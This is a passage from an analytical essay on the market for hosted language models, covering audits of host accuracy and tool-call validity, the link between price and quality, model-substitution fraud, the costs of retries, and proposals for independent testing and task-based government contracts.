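Moonshot later began checking the hosts of its own models after users complained, focusing on tool calls, the formatted requests an agent writes to use a search engine, database or other program. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sent 4,000 requests to each host in November 2025 and counted how many of the tool calls had a valid format. With K2 Thinking, 11 outside hosts scored between 83% and 100%, and with an earlier version of K2, 12 hosts scored between 72% and 100%.

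Such gaps matter for agents because errors compound. If a job takes ten tool calls and one invalid call ruins it, a host that gets 87% of calls right completes only about 25% of jobs. Most software lets an agent retry an invalid call, so the real loss is smaller.

Many of these hosts were probably careless rather than trying to save money. Four of them scored 72–73% on the earlier model, close to the 73% and 76% that Moonshot got from two standard open-source serving programs, SGLang and vLLM. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer whose first attempt to run K2 on vLLM also did far worse than Moonshot's own service. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that the choice of serving software often shifts a model's accuracy by several percentage points. Moonshot AI says in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that many of the odd scores came from wrong settings, and that it now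 gives hosts early access so they can test their systems before a release. Moonshot gains if customers decide that its own service is safest, but it has published most of its tests so others can repeat them.

*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cheaper hosts give worse answers. The table shows results for six open models on 150 school maths problems per host, with prices per million tokens.

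| Model | Hosts | Range of scores | Cheapest host | Lowest-scoring host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8 | 94–96% | 96% at $0.60 | 94% at $1.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4 | 93–95% | 94% at $0.12 | 93% at $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 76–85% | 79% at $0.03 | 76% at $0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 56–96% | 96% at $0.21 | 56% at $1.27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | 95–97% | 96% at $0.45 | 95% at $0.75 |
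| Mistral Small 24B | 2 | 96–97% | 97% at $0.17 | 96% at $0.19 |

The worst host of Llama 3.3 70B charged six times as much as the cheapest. It scored only a few points lower on a test of general knowledge, so a customer who tried it on factual questions might have missed the fault.

Across all the models and tests, the median correlation between a host's price and its accuracy was +0.05, or practically zero. The correlation between price and response time was −0.61, so cheaper hosts tended to be slower. These results are much more consistent with cheaper hosts processing requests in larger batches than with them secretly cutting quality.

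Choosing the cheapest host was still risky. It scored more than five points below the best host in 28% of model-task combinations, compared with 17% for the most expensive host. Quality also slipped at one host during the study while list prices mostly stayed the same. A comparison between hosts can't show what would happen if a policy pushed all prices down at once. Even careful hosts might then have to cut something.

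Outright fraud seems to be rare on OpenRouter. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identified models by their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell", since a model that gives an unusual answer tends to repeat it. Of 96 services selling 13 open models, 92 matched the model they advertised. One sold Google's Gemma 4 as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and on the day of the audit it handled four of ten ordinary requests for Maverick. The company insisted that it was serving Maverick, but the service disappeared from OpenRouter within a week of Parikh's report. Another service behaved like the advertised model with its reasoning switched off, and Parikh couldn't settle the other two cases. Unofficial resellers may be a bigger risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from OpenAI's.

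### When the cheaper model costs more

Even an honestly described cheap model can be a bad buy if it fails often. Suppose a company can choose between two models for a routine job, under these assumptions:

- An attempt costs 50 cents with the stronger model and 10 cents with the cheaper one.
- The stronger model succeeds 90% of the time and the cheaper one 50%.
- The chance of success is the same on every attempt, and the company keeps trying until one works.
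- An employee who costs $30 an hour spends two minutes checking each attempt, which adds $1.
- The employee catches every failure, and a failed attempt does no other harm.

The cost per completed task is the cost of an attempt, including the check, divided by the success rate.

| | Stronger model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attempts | 1.11 | 2 |
| Cost per completed task if checking is free | $0.56 | $0.20 |
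| Cost per completed task if each check costs $1 | $1.67 | $2.20 |

With the employee's time included, the cheaper model costs 32% more per completed task. The two models cost the same when a check costs 40 cents, which pays for 48 seconds of the employee's time. A programmer whose software tests the results automatically should therefore use the cheaper model, while a law firm that has to read every draft probably shouldn't.

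In practice, retries work less well than this. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) tested 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and changing bookings. Alibaba's small Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.7% of attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, it would almost certainly have completed every task at least once, but it never completed about 11% of them. It completed only 10.9% of the tasks all 20 times, compared with 47.5% for Claude Opus 5, which succeeded on 66.5% of attempts. Many failed attempts also changed the company's records and then ended normally, so a failure can do damage that nobody notices at first.

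For some work, a cheap model may be useless however little its tokens cost. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), two of five lower-priced models solved none of 30 tasks that required using a computer terminal.

### Efficiency and new abilities

Price competition might also shift researchers' time from making models more capable to making them cheaper. The Chinese labs that Chan describes focus more on efficiency and trail the American frontier, but their shortage of chips could explain both.

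The American releases of 2026 show little sign so far of a trade-off between price and quality. In September OpenAI and Anthropic each followed a flagship with a much cheaper model within three weeks, and Woolf considers Anthropic's cheaper model, Opus 5.5, better than Fable 5.1. To him, the labs' cheaper models don't appear to have "cut any corners" on quality. He calls GPT-6 Sol a dud, but OpenAI replaced it within a week with GPT-6.1 Sol, which suggests that a visible drop in quality doesn't last long when customers can easily switch. Woolf's judgments are one programmer's impressions, though, and labs had probably planned many of the releases before the price cuts began in July.

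Efficiency research can also lead to new abilities. According to Chan, the method that reduced the computation Moonshot's models need to refer back to earlier text also lets them handle up to a million tokens at once. A lab that needs fewer chips to serve its customers has more left for training. A longer-term risk is that if customers stopped paying for frontier models, the developers of small models would have less to distil.

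Most users may want this shift anyway. A company that uses a model to handle refunds gains little from its ability to prove theorems, and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has praised Qwen as fast, capable and cheap. The popularity of open-weight models on OpenRouter suggests that many developers agree. But closed models still received most of the spending there, so buyers also pay a lot for ability when they need it. I think a general retreat from frontier research is therefore unlikely while customers remain free to choose. It would be more likely under a price cap that also applied to the best models.

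### Protecting quality

The simplest safeguard would be a rule requiring every host to publish the precision, context length and default reasoning setting of each model it sells, and to announce any change. Ten of the 37 services that Mei and colleagues examined did not state their precision. The rule should also cover text that a provider adds to each request, because this text can affect the answer and the bill. Parikh paid for 1,247 input tokens to ask Grok 4.7 a one-line question that took 12 tokens on an older OpenAI model.

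Precision labels alone won't protect buyers, since He and colleagues found that services stating the same precision could differ sharply in accuracy. Independent testing would help, and it is cheap. Parikh's whole audit cost $7.20 in API charges, so a public office could afford to run a larger one every week. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest host could recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the real model. Testers should therefore use ordinary accounts and questions that look like normal work, and change them often.

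A government could ask subsidized hosts for stronger proof. *DiFR* (2025) compares a host's output, token by token, with what the published model would have written, though harmless formatting differences can also increase the measured difference. *IMMACULATE* (2026) combines random audits with computations that an auditor can verify. Checks on closed models would need the lab's cooperation.

When the government is the buyer, it can pay for completed tasks instead of tokens, but the contract has to make the supplier bear the cost of failures. In the example above, if an agency paid a fixed price per accepted task and did the checking itself, the supplier would spend 56 cents per task with the stronger model and 20 cents with the cheaper one. It would choose the cheaper one, and the agency would have to check almost twice as many attempts. If the contract also deducted $1 for every rejected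 attempt, those costs would rise to 67 cents and $1.20, and the supplier would choose the stronger model.

The agency would also need to define a completed task clearly. Li and colleagues checked the records after each attempt and rejected the attempt if any change was wrong, missing or extra. The agency could do the same for refunds or permit applications, but it would have to assign the cases itself, because suppliers would otherwise take the easy ones.
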